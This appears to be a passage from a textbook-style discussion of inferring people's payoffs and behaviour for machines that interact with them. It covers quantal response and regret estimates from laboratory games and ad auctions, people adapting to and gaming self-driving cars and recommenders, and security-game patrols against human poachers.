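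A merging car could use the same idea on the two drivers who both Yield 70% of the time. Suppose it merges slowly, and the longer wait loses a driver who Yields an extra 2 points. The careless driver's gap falls from 11 to 9, so she Yields 67% of the time. The careful driver's gap falls from 0.85 to −1.15, so she Yields 24% of the time. If the car starts with equal probabilities for the two, it will typically need about eight merges to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the longer wait loses her only an extra half a point, the rates are 69% and 59%, and the car will typically need more than a hundred merges.

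The car can do this only because the number of points lost by the extra wait is known. That number sets the scale, which the yielding rate alone can't provide. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) studies followers who make the same kind of errors over a continuous range of actions. The leader there also uses both the follower's costs and the follower's λ to work out her best strategy.

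### Estimating payoffs that the researcher already knows

Nobody can look up a driver's true payoffs to check an estimate. In laboratory games, researchers set the payoffs, so they can hide one, estimate it from how people played, and compare the estimate with the true value. Nisan and Noti did this with Selten and Chmura's twelve two-by-two games, and Noti later used the same data to test more methods. The data come from 108 sessions, each with four row players and four column players. For each session, both studies hid each of the game's eight payoffs in turn, which gave 864 estimates per method.

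In Game 1, the earlier example for quantal regret, Up earns the row player x against Left and 0 against Right, and Down earns 9 and 10. In the session used there, row players chose Up with frequency p = 0.11 and their opponents chose Left with frequency q = 0.68. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, Up and Down must be worth the same to the row player, so

q × x = 9q + 10(1 − q), which gives x = 10/q − 1 = 13.7.

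The Nash method uses this equation to infer the row player's payoff entirely from her opponents' choices. If she had chosen Up 89% of the time instead of 11%, the estimate of what she earns from Up would still be 13.7.

Quantal response uses her choices as well. Its estimate is

x = (Nash estimate) + ln(p/(1 − p)) / (λq).

If she chooses Up exactly half the time, the second term is zero and the two methods agree. If she chooses Up less often, Up must be worth less to her than Down, and the estimate falls. With Noti's λ of 1.05,

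x = 13.7 + ln(0.11/0.89) / (1.05 × 0.68) = 13.7 − 2.9 = 10.8.

The true value was 10. Quantal regret came even closer in this session, at 10.2.

The estimate depends heavily on λ. It would have been 7.6 with λ = 0.5 and 12.2 with λ = 2. Noti took the value of 1.05 from a fit to these same games with all the payoffs known, which would not be possible if a payoff were truly unknown. The sample sizes in the two sampling models were fitted in the same way. Quantal regret depended less on such fitting. Its λ came from a rule of thumb, and the results did not change when Noti instead fitted λ for each game from the other eleven.

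The table gives Noti's results across all sessions. Payoffs in the games ran from 0 to 22, and she limited every estimate to that range. The root mean squared error gives extra weight to large mistakes. A hit is an estimate within 3 points of the true value.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81.1% |
| Action-sampling equilibrium | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85.4% |
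| Payoff-sampling equilibrium | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85.0% |
| Impulse-balance equilibrium | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82.1% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 2.82 | 2.25 | 82.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 68.9% |

Nash equilibrium did worst on every measure, and its root mean squared error was statistically significantly higher than that of each behavioural method. The order of the other methods depended on the measure. Quantal regret had the lowest root mean squared error but fewer hits than any of the four behavioural equilibria, whose estimates were often very close but occasionally far off. Of these four, only impulse balance had a statistically significantly higher error than quantal regret, so these data don't clearly favour either quantal regret or the sampling models.

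Some of quantal response's large errors may arise because its formula divides the correction by q, the frequency with which the opponent makes the hidden payoff possible. If the opponents in Game 1 had chosen Left only 10% of the time, the correction would have been 20 points instead of 2.9. A payoff that rarely comes up has little effect on behaviour, so a small departure from the model can change the estimate a lot. Quantal regret avoids such extremes because it averages over all possible values, which pulls its estimates towards the middle of the range.

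That range also helped, since 0 and 22 were the lowest and highest payoffs in the experiment. A real analyst would have to guess these limits. When Noti allowed values up to 40, all the methods made larger errors. Her conclusions stayed the same except that impulse balance became less accurate than Nash equilibrium.

The averages combine games with very different errors. Nisan and Noti report that the error of quantal regret was about 1 point in one game and 4 in another. The estimates are also more accurate for groups than for individuals. When Nisan and Noti estimated payoffs from each person's choices separately, the error rose from 2.3 to 3.0 for quantal regret and from 3.4 to 4.7 for Nash equilibrium.

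Extra knowledge about the game can matter as much as the choice of method. In half of the games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total, so an analyst who knew the total could combine evidence from both players. This reduced the error of quantal regret from 2.33 to 1.94. The error of the simpler method, which chooses the value with the least regret, fell from 2.90 to 1.66, making it the more accurate of the two.

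### What a click is worth

Auctions are the main practical use of these methods. People who run an auction platform can see what advertisers bid but not what a click is worth to them, which they need to know to judge whether a different design would work better. Nekipelov and colleagues estimated advertisers' values from real auctions, so there were no known true values to check the estimates against.

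Nisan and Noti tested value estimates on data from an earlier laboratory experiment in which 120 people acted as advertisers. In each session, five bidders competed for five advertising positions, which attracted clicks between 2% and 38% of the time. An auction took place every second for 25 minutes, and bidders could change their bids whenever they liked. In each group, a click was worth 21 coins to one bidder and 27, 33, 39 and 45 to the other four.

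Half of the sessions used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because she takes part. Bidding one's true value is then the best choice whatever the others do, so an analyst who assumes equilibrium can take a person's average bid as her value. The other sessions used the generalised second-price rule, common in search advertising, under which each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. That auction has many equilibria. One established method of inferring values, by Varian, assumes that bidders reach a particular equilibrium. Another, by Athey and Nekipelov, assumes that each bidder best-responds to the range of bids she faces over many auctions.

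The errors in the table are root mean squared errors in coins, and a hit is an estimate within 6 coins of the truth.

| Auction and method | Error | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| **VCG:** equilibrium | 6.5 | 62% |
| **VCG:** least regret | 6.3 | 63% |
| **VCG:** quantal regret | 4.2 | 82% |
| **Second-price:** Varian's equilibrium | 9.7 | 48% |
| **Second-price:** Athey and Nekipelov | 9.9 | 42% |
| **Second-price:** least regret | 8.0 | 57% |
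| **Second-price:** quantal regret | 5.1 | 82% |

Nisan and Noti considered values from 1 to 60 coins when they calculated regret. An analyst who ignored the bids and guessed the middle of that range, 30.5, for everyone would have had an error of 8.8 coins. In the second-price auctions, both equilibrium methods did worse than this guess, while quantal regret did much better. Quantal regret's accuracy therefore cannot come only from pulling estimates towards the middle.

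The poor results for equilibrium are partly due to players' inexperience. When Nisan and Noti dropped the first half of each session, the errors of both equilibrium methods in the second-price auctions fell to about 8 coins. Quantal regret also improved, to an error of 4.5 coins and 92% hits. But equilibrium described the bids themselves poorly. Only 13% of the second-price auctions fitted Varian's equilibrium for any set of values, and the analysts had to adjust the bids in the rest, though usually not by much.

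Accuracy also depended on whether bidders knew their own values. Half of the groups were told what a click was worth to them, and the others had to work it out from their earnings. In the second-price auctions, quantal regret had an error of 3.7 coins for bidders who knew their value and 6.2 for those who did not. Real advertisers often have to estimate what a click is worth, so the larger error may be the better guide to the method's accuracy in practice.

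### Seven known payoffs out of eight

In the two-by-two games, the analyst knows every payoff except one. The seven known payoffs fix the scale, which is why λ and the gap do not run together as they do in the merge. If he also had to estimate what Up earns against Right in Game 1, call it y, the same session would tell him only that

0.68x + 0.32y = 7.3.

This fits x = 10.8 with y = 0, but also x = 6.1 with y = 10. He could separate the two payoffs with sessions in which opponents played Left at a different rate, provided λ stayed the same. The games are also very small. Noti leaves games with several equilibria or more than one unknown payoff to future work.

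Both studies treat the money a player could earn as her true utility. But a row player might pass up some money because she thinks the split is unfair. A method that correctly inferred her preferences would then estimate a utility different from the payoff on her screen, and the researchers would count the difference as an error. The experiments therefore test whether a method can recover the incentives the researchers set, which match people's preferences only to the extent that people play for the money.

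For a real merge, the analyst knows none of the driver's payoffs. He might estimate what a minute is worth to drivers from choices that involve money, such as how much they will pay to use a faster toll lane, and then try to express the harm of a collision in the same units. But to infer that harm from how often drivers yield, he would need to know λ for a driver who has two seconds to react to a merging car. That λ may differ from the one for toll lanes, which drivers may choose far more carefully.

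## What happens when people adapt to the machine

Machines that learn from recorded behaviour rely on people continuing to behave as they did in the records. But designers usually collect those records before the machine exists, and people may behave differently after interacting with it a few times. This possibility is the main argument for equilibrium models, but in experiments where people interacted with the same machine many times, a planner that assumed equilibrium also became less accurate.

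### Forecasts that stop being true

The economist Robert Lucas made this objection in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Governments were using models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that the patterns in the data depended partly on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy would change those patterns. For example, past data showed low unemployment when inflation was high. But if a government kept inflation high to reduce unemployment, workers and firms would come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the benefit would disappear. This is why the econometricians in the earlier auction example estimate bidders' values and not just their bidding habits.

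In *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*, Azaria (2022) applies a similar argument to machines. Designers often fit a fixed model of human behaviour and then choose the machine actions that perform best against that model. People adapt to those actions to suit their own goals, so the machine performs worse than its designers predicted. Azaria gives the example of a car that stops on a highway whenever it predicts that a pedestrian is about to cross. People may be tempted to cross highways despite the danger, and mischievous children may make cars stop for fun.

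In the merging example, suppose the 70% yielding rate comes from cars that Went in half of their merges. If a machine always Goes, drivers may come to expect it, and the rate may rise to 90%. Going would then be worth 13 × 0.9 − 10 = 1.7, which is more than the 1 that the machine gets by waiting for a driver who Goes. But at the recorded rate of 70%, Going is worth −0.9, so a machine that trusts the records always yields and never discovers this. Drivers then learn to Go, and perhaps only 50% would yield if the machine did Go, which would make Going worth −3.5. The machine could discover the 90% rate only by Going while three drivers in ten still fail to yield.

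People learn to exploit a car that always gives way. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had 18 people play an online game in which they crossed a one-lane bridge 20 times while a self-driving car approached from the other side. Each crossing paid 13 cents, minus 1 cent for every two seconds it took. The car that started closer had the right of way, but the self-driving car backed off whenever a person drove onto the bridge. Sixteen of the 18 took the car's turn at least once, and once they discovered that this worked, they tended to do it at every opportunity. Only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair, while 91% described the car's as fair.

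### Equilibrium planners go out of date too

A best-response model would have predicted what happened on the bridge, because taking the car's turn earned people more money. But the same kind of model did badly when drivers met a Stackelberg planner 36 times, in the study that Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) first reported in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*.

The car's reward fell as the person drove faster, and fell by 10 if they collided. Its planner modelled the person's reward as rising with speed and falling by 100 in a collision. Participants saw a score based on these payoffs throughout the experiment, so the planner had more information about their incentives than a real car would. The car treated each meeting as a new game. Each participant met it 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout.

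The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and then chose whether to yield or pass. They passed the car significantly more often in the last meeting than in the first on the highway and at the intersection. Their choices did not change significantly at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The 10 people in the simulator used a steering wheel and pedals, and by the end they got significantly further along the road in all three settings. Participants had practised without the car until they reached expert-level scores, so better driving skills are unlikely to explain the change.

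The scoring stayed the same throughout, so the most likely explanation is that people's beliefs about the car changed. Someone who has seen the same manoeuvre ten times can speed up or change lanes before the car begins it. The planner's model excludes this because it treats the person as the follower in a Stackelberg game, who moves second. An equilibrium theorist can therefore be right that people's goals are stable and still make bad predictions if the model leaves out what people learn about the machine.

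Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) model some of this learning in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. In their task, a person and a robot clear a table together over three rounds and share a reward of 1 for every object that ends up in a bin. Only the robot knows that it may knock a bin off the table when it reaches for the nearest bottle, and that it cannot lift the other bottle while that bottle is full of water.

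| | Person clears cups | Also moves the bin | Also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot does nothing** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Robot picks up the nearest bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Robot picks up both bottles** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, the person only clears cups. Each time the robot tries an action, she has a probability α of learning the true payoffs in that action's row, and once she has learned them she best-responds to that action. She learns nothing about the other rows, so Nikolaidis and colleagues call this partial adaptation. They compared it with a model of complete adaptation, in which she has the same chance of learning the whole table from any one action.

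With α = 0.9, if the person adapts completely, the robot's best plan is to start with the nearest bottle, which earns 1, and try both bottles afterwards. The expected total is 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. But if she learns only about what she has seen, she will not know to empty the second bottle in round two, and the total falls to 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6. The robot then does better to try both bottles in round one and fail, because the expected total is 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56.

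In an experiment with 60 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that a robot that planned for partial adaptation earned 42% more on average than one that planned for complete adaptation when it had to infer what people had learned. It earned 52% more when an experimenter asked people what they had learned after each round and told the robot. The value of α was too optimistic, since only 73% of people had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, though everyone had by the third. The participants also wanted the same outcome as the robot and used what they learned to help it, unlike Sagheb and colleagues' drivers, who used what they learned to get around the car.

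### Acting to change what the machine learns

People can also adapt to the learning itself. If someone knows that a machine is drawing conclusions from her behaviour, she may act differently in order to change those conclusions. (People who teach a machine in an assistance game do this too, but there the machine wants what they want.)

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, study this in people who use recommendation algorithms. They define a naive user as someone who responds to each recommendation z_t with the behaviour b_t that she would enjoy most at that moment, the one that maximises U(z_t, b_t). A strategic user chooses a policy that maximises the expected value of

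U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + … + U(z_T, b_T),

taking into account how she thinks her behaviour will affect later recommendations. Suppose she would gain 1 from watching a cat video, but expects the algorithm to fill her next ten recommendations with cats, each worth 0.3 less to her than what she would otherwise see. A naive user watches the video. A strategic user skips it, because watching would cost her 3 later on.

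To test for such behaviour, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. Every participant heard randomly chosen songs, whatever they clicked. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, some people read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4. The average for people who received neither description was in between.

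Separately, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. They liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped more songs within five seconds and listened to each song for less time. The extra likes and dislikes came mainly from people who used music services often and so had more to gain from good recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported trying to influence recommendation algorithms in everyday life. Some ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too much of them.

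The explanation that people were trying to improve their own recommendations fits one result less well. If it were right, the description of the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected to receive recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. Some participants may have taken the description as an instruction and followed it, though that would not explain why people who read about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people who read no description.

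A clone trained on clicks under one algorithm may mispredict clicks under the next. Inverse reinforcement learning has a further problem, because a strategic user's decision to skip a song is poor evidence that she dislikes it.

A driver could mislead a merging machine in a similar way. If she Goes when the machine Goes, they crash and she gets −10 instead of the 1 she would get by Yielding. But if the machine concludes that she never yields, it will wait for her at each later merge, and she will get 3 instead of 1. After six such merges, she will have gained more than she lost in the crash. If the machine brakes in time to avoid the crash, she benefits immediately. The bluff would work only on a machine that recognises her, because a fleet that pools its data would spread most of the benefit to other drivers.

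*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows how a follower can profit by imitating someone with different payoffs. In its example, a ranger patrols one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B, and the two types are equally likely. Each cell gives the payoffs of the ranger, a type A poacher and a type B poacher, in that order.

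| | Attack on area 1 | Attack on area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranger patrols area 1** | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| **Ranger patrols area 2** | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

Against type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher, and if he breaks the tie in the ranger's favour by attacking area 1, the ranger earns 0.5. Against type B, the ranger should patrol each area half the time, which earns 0. A ranger who learns the poacher's type from his behaviour and then plays the matching strategy earns 0.25 on average.

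But a type A poacher can do better by responding to patrols as type B would. The ranger then patrols each area half the time, and the poacher earns 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1 from attacking area 1, instead of 0. The ranger earns 0 against both types.

The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 just over half the time against anyone who behaves like type B. A real type B poacher will then attack area 2, so a type A poacher imitating him must attack it too. Attacking area 2 gives type A a negative payoff, so he prefers to behave as himself. The ranger loses 0.005 against type B but again earns 0.5 against type A, for an average of 0.2475.

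Finding such a policy is much harder in larger games. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best one is computationally intractable in general. The problem becomes easier if the leader can choose at random between strategies for each type and makes honesty every follower's best option. They also show that deception sometimes helps both sides. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who successfully pretends to value cooperation can bring about a cooperative outcome.

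*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies a follower who chooses the equilibrium that is best for him from all those he can trick the leader into learning. Both papers assume that the follower understands how the leader learns, but Cen and colleagues' participants had only a rough idea of the algorithm. Gan and colleagues tested their policies on randomly generated games, not on people.

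### Retraining and its limits

An obvious remedy is to keep collecting data. Azaria suggests that designers fit a model of people, find the machine that does best against that model, run the machine with a new group of people, and fit the model again. He has not tested this, and he warns that both sides may end up behaving selfishly.

Retraining can get stuck in the merge example. Suppose the proportion of drivers who yield to a machine settles at 0.5 + 0.4g, where g is the share of merges in which the machine Goes. Then 70% of drivers yield to a machine that Goes half the time, 90% to one that always Goes and 50% to one that almost never does. A designer who starts with the records in which 70% of drivers yielded builds a machine that yields. If that machine occasionally Goes as a test, only half of drivers now yield, so the retrained machine still yields. The forecast is now accurate, and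 the machine earns about 1 per merge, assuming that drivers Go when it yields.

If the first records had come from cars that always chose Go, retraining would have settled on Go, which earns 1.7. Each policy is the best response to the data it generates, so retraining alone cannot show that one earns more than the other.

Azaria also suggests giving the model the machine's behaviour as an input. A model that had learned the relationship between g and the yielding rate could calculate the machine's average payoff for any policy,

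g × [13 × (0.5 + 0.4g) − 10] + (1 − g) = 5.2g² − 4.5g + 1.

The machine's payoff is 1 when it always yields, 0.05 when it Goes half the time and 1.7 when it always Goes. The payoff stays below 1 until the machine Goes in about 87% of merges, so a designer who started with a machine that always yields and made it slightly more assertive at each update would see worse results and reverse the change. The designer could use the model to compare always yielding with always Going, but only if someone has recorded how drivers respond to machines with very different policies.

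### Planning for people who learn

Sagheb and colleagues (2025) have the machine estimate how a person adapts while it interacts with her. Her action depends on the situation and on her current strategy z, such as driving aggressively or defensively. A second set of parameters, φ, describes how she changes strategy in response to the machine, and φ can itself change as she gains experience. The machine cannot observe z or φ directly, so it keeps a probability distribution over them and updates it from her actions. When it plans, it accounts for how its behaviour will affect later interactions.

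Twenty people drove alongside this planner, the original Stackelberg planner, and a Stackelberg planner with random noise added to its actions. They met each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. All three influenced people at first. By the end, people had learned to avoid the influence of both Stackelberg planners, but the new planner still slowed them down on the highway and crossed the intersection ahead of them. It also had fewer collisions at the intersection than either of the others.

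People rated the new planner as harder to predict than the other two, which may be part of why it kept its influence. In an earlier experiment, Sagheb and colleagues had deliberately made a drone unpredictable while 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with it. They rewarded the drone for keeping people uncertain about its goal, and in practice it switched at random between giving way early and late. It spent less time backing away from people than a drone with a Stackelberg planner did.

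Whether this counts as a remedy depends on the machine's purpose. Sagheb and colleagues rewarded their car for slowing people down, so people scored lower when it succeeded. A driver on a real road would probably prefer a car she can predict.

Cooper and colleagues instead made the consequences of people's behaviour easy to learn. In a second group of 37 people, the car followed the right-of-way rules until someone took its turn. In the next round it drove onto the bridge first and blocked the way. To decide how to do this, they calculated a Stackelberg punishment, which is the policy π_R that maximises

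the car's payoff V_R(π_R, BR(π_R)), subject to V_H(π_R, BR(π_R)) ≤ θ.

Here V_H is the person's payoff, BR(π_R) is her best response, and θ is the most she can earn against the car, which they set at 2 cents. In the simplified game they used for the calculation, crossing first was worth about 12 cents to a person and crossing second about 10. Taking the car's turn therefore gained her about 2 cents and cost her at least 8 in the next round.

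Most of the people who took the car's turn stopped after a few punishments, and 73% of the group described their own driving as fair. The car also honked when someone took its turn and throughout the punishment round, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. The method requires the car to meet the same person again and recognise her, which would be rare on a public road.

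Another of Azaria's suggestions is to have the machine maximise a weighted average of both sides' utilities,

β × u_machine + (1 − β) × u_person,

with β between 0 and 1. People tend to depart from a model's predictions in ways that benefit them, so a plan that already gives weight to their interests should lose less when they do. Azaria cites his own earlier work as evidence that this helps. But the machine then needs to know the person's utility, which is hard to recover from behaviour.

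### Finding what a person wants without estimating her cost

Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, avoid estimating the person's utility by using her adaptation as a source of information. Their machine tries to reach the outcome she likes best, although it never sees her cost and does not try to infer it. In the simplest version, she chooses a number h, the machine chooses m, and her cost is

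c(h, m) = ½h² + ½m²,

which is lowest when both are zero. The machine starts with a guess, ĥ and m̂, at the best pair of numbers. Each round has two trials. In the first, the machine holds m at m̂, lets the person settle, and takes her choice as its new ĥ. In the second, it uses the rule

m = (h − ĥ) + m̂,

with the values of ĥ and m̂ from the start of the round, so that m moves whenever she moves. Wherever m ends up becomes the new m̂.

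Suppose the machine starts with ĥ = 0 and m̂ = 0.64. In the first trial, the person cannot affect m, so she chooses h = 0. In the second, she can lower m by choosing h below zero. Her cost is lowest at h = −0.32, which makes m equal to 0.32. The machine adopts 0.32 as its new guess, and in later rounds the guess falls to 0.16, 0.08 and so on. The machine learns which way to move from her choices, even though she is only reducing her own cost.

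Isa and colleagues tested the method on 140 people in four experiments, in which the person and the machine each controlled one or two numbers. As in the earlier cursor experiments, the screen showed participants their current cost. In all four experiments, the machine's guesses converged over ten rounds on the best outcome for the person and closely matched simulations.

The method allows people to behave differently from how they did in any earlier data, but it requires them to find their best response to each new rule within 10 to 25 seconds. The researchers had also set the quantity that participants were trying to reduce. This machine has no competing goal, unlike Chasnov and colleagues' machine, which steered people towards its own best outcome, so the person has no reason to mislead it. A merging driver would have a reason, because she and the machine are each trying to go first.

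## Playing against people: patrols, poachers and Diplomacy

When a person has a reason to mislead a machine, its designer might prefer a policy that works whatever the person does. Game theory can supply one if there are only two players and their interests are exactly opposed, and the machine then doesn't need a model of the person. Most conflicts don't meet both conditions, and in those a model can help or do harm, depending on how good it is.

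### What an equilibrium guarantees

Suppose a ranger can patrol one of two areas each night, and a poacher sets snares in one of them. The snares catch nothing if the ranger patrols that area. Otherwise, they catch three animals in area 1 or one in area 2. The poacher wants to catch as many animals as possible and the ranger wants him to catch as few as possible, so the game is zero-sum.

If the ranger patrols area 1 with probability x, the poacher expects 3(1 − x) animals from area 1 and x from area 2. These are equal at x = 3/4, where he averages 0.75 animals whichever area he chooses. This is the ranger's maximin policy, which makes her worst possible result as good as it can be. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that when both players in a finite two-player zero-sum game follow maximin policies, they are in equilibrium. The ranger can publish her probabilities, because the poacher can't use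 them to average more than 0.75 animals.

She may still miss a chance to save more animals. If this poacher habitually goes to area 1 on 60% of nights, she could patrol there every night and lose only 0.4 animals a night on average. But if she is wrong about him and he always goes to area 2, she would lose one a night. With the equilibrium policy she loses 0.75 in both cases, so by ignoring his habits she gives up at most the animals she could have saved by exploiting them.

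The guarantee fails when one side's gain isn't the other's loss. In the mixed equilibrium of the merge, the machine Goes 3 times in 14 and earns about 0.21 on average. Against a driver who always Goes, the same policy earns an average of −1.36. The machine could secure an average of 0.21 against any driver by Going once in 14 merges, but that isn't an equilibrium policy.

The guarantee also fails with three players, even in a zero-sum game. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If everyone chooses at random, they are in equilibrium and each averages 0. But if two of them always make the same choice, whether by agreement or out of shared habit, the third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 on average.

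### Committing to a random patrol

In a security game, a defender has too few guards to cover every target, so she assigns them at random. The attacker studies the patrols and then picks a target. If she covers target i with probability x_i, an attack there is worth

x_i × R_i^d + (1 − x_i) × P_i^d to the defender, and
x_i × P_i^a + (1 − x_i) × R_i^a to the attacker,

where R is the reward for getting the better outcome at that target and P the penalty for getting the worse one. Los Angeles International Airport used a system of this kind, called ARMOR, which assumed a perfectly rational attacker.

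Here is a case with one guard and two targets.

| | Attacker, if unguarded | Attacker, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded | Defender, if guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| **Target 2** | 2 | −2 | −10 | 2 |

If the guard covers target 1 with probability x, the attacker expects 4 − 6x from target 1 and 4x − 2 from target 2. He prefers target 1 when x is below 0.6 and target 2 when it is above. The defender gets 2x − 1 from an attack on target 1 and 2 − 12x from an attack on target 2. She therefore raises x as far as she can without making him switch to target 2. At x = 0.6 he is indifferent, and if he attacks target 1 she gets 0.2.

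Who leads matters less here than it did in the merge. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that the defender's Stackelberg policy is also a Nash policy, provided that guards who can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of that group. The defender can then use the same patrol whether or not the attacker has watched her first.

The weakness is that the two targets are tied for the attacker at x = 0.6. If he chooses by quantal response, he is equally likely to attack either one, so the defender averages −2.5 instead of 0.2. If she knows that his λ is 1, she does best to cover target 1 only about a third of the time, which raises her average to −0.44.

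In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that protects against mistakes without predicting them. Whenever the attacker departs from his best target, the defender may lose no more than β times what he loses by it. With β = 1, our defender needs

(2x − 1) − (2 − 12x) ≤ (4 − 6x) − (4x − 2),

so x can be at most 0.375.

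| Patrol | Covers target 1 | Payoff against a best response | Payoff against quantal response, λ = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 60% | 0.20 | −2.50 | −5.20 |
| **MATCH** | 37.5% | −0.25 | −0.46 | −2.50 |
| **Quantal response** | 33% | −0.33 | −0.44 | −2.00 |
| **Maximin** | 21% | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.57 |

In this example, MATCH does nearly as well against the erratic attacker as a patrol designed for him, without requiring the defender to estimate λ.

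### Contests in the laboratory

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested such patrols in an online game with three guards and eight gates, which were based on the airport's eight terminals. Players saw the reward, the penalty and the probability of a guard at every gate, then chose one gate to attack. Each person played 40 games, earned a cent a point and learned the results only at the end. There were seven sets of payoffs, with ten patrols for each, and most patrols were tested against more than 80 people.

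Patrols built on quantal response did significantly better than the equilibrium patrol on six of the seven sets, and better than maximin on all seven. On average, 67% of players did not attack the gate a perfectly rational attacker would have chosen.

The first set of payoffs shows how much this can hurt the defender. The equilibrium patrol made all eight gates worth almost the same to an attacker, and its success depended on him choosing gate 6, where an attack would earn the defender about 2.7 points. Only 23% of players did so. Another 36% attacked gate 8, which was guarded just 7% of the time and where the defender lost an average of 4 points. The choices Yang and colleagues published imply an average defender score of −1.59 for the equilibrium patrol, −0.55 for maximin and 0.21 for a quantal-response patrol with λ = 0.76.

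So a model of human error beat an assumption of perfect play. But when Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal-response patrol on 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better on 42 and significantly worse on 6. The quantal-response model failed a statistical test of fit on 83 of the sets. A bad estimate of λ did not fully explain MATCH's advantage. Pita and colleagues took 15 of the sets that MATCH had won and estimated λ separately for each, getting values from 0.01 to 1.39. With these new estimates, MATCH still did significantly better on 8 sets, and the other 7 showed no significant difference.

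The next step was to improve the model. In quantal response, an attacker weighs the expected value of each target. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced this with a simple weighted sum of what players saw on the screen,

−9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty),

where the penalty is a negative number. They called the result subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. According to these weights, an extra ten percentage points of coverage puts people off as much as losing 2.7 points of reward, however much is at stake. That is irrational, but it matched people's choices on 51% of the sets of payoffs, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

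Across 22 new sets of payoffs, the SUQR patrol beat MATCH significantly on 13 and lost on 1. Much of this advantage came from knowing what people pay attention to. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH SUQR's weighted sum and used the model to choose β, SUQR won only 5 and lost 3. Good data on people therefore mattered more than the choice between predicting their errors and guarding against them.

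Online players may be poor stand-ins for real attackers, so Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts played somewhat more rationally, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77 for the online players. The SUQR patrol still scored higher than the equilibrium patrol on all 22 sets, 19 of them significantly. With weights fitted to the online players, its lead over MATCH shrank to 6 wins and 3 losses. In a larger game with 24 gates, the SUQR patrol won 8 and lost 3 with the old weights, and won 11 and lost 1 after Nguyen and colleagues refitted them to 388 choices from that game.

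### Learning while the attacker learns

These contests were one-off games, so they couldn't show what happens when a defender and the same attackers keep adapting to each other. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues had people play poachers in five rounds over several weeks. A map divided a park into 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger at any time. The first round always used a maximin patrol, because there were no data yet. After each round, the researchers refitted their model of the players and used it to design the next patrol. An average of 38 people played each round.

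After the first update, a version of SUQR scored −5.26 in the second round on one map, where keeping the maximin patrol would have scored −0.18. On another map, the same model took all five rounds to make up its early losses. The researchers traced the problem to the maximin patrol having shown players only a few levels of coverage, so the model had to predict their reactions to other levels without data. Data from more players facing the same patrol would not have helped.

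Players were also more likely to attack a similar cell again after a success. About 75% of those who succeeded in one round did so in the next, compared with 52% of those who failed. Kar and colleagues built both findings into a model called SHARP. It raises the predicted appeal of cells similar to those where attacks have succeeded, but gives this adjustment little weight in early rounds. On the first of those maps, SHARP scored −0.10 in the second round, slightly better than maximin, and did better than the other models in every later round.

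A defender who starts without data therefore has good reason to begin with a cautious patrol and move away from it slowly. In a real park, a round can last for months, and animals would die in a bad second round. Researchers are still working on how to protect against a wrong model, which is the stated purpose of the deception strategy in *Beyond Best Response* (2026).

### Predicting real poachers

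A version of SUQR that fits separate weights to each attack performed worst in the five-round game on both maps where the researchers tested it. The same version was the basis of the original PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), a system that plans ranger patrols in real parks.

Rangers' records are much harder to learn from than laboratory choices. Poachers hide their snares, so an area where rangers found nothing may still contain some. If rangers find 40% of snares, an area where poachers strike one month in ten will look like one where they strike one month in 25. Nguyen (2016) addressed this with CAPTURE, a behavioural model that accounts for missed snares. Nguyen also criticised SUQR for using only three or four features of each area.

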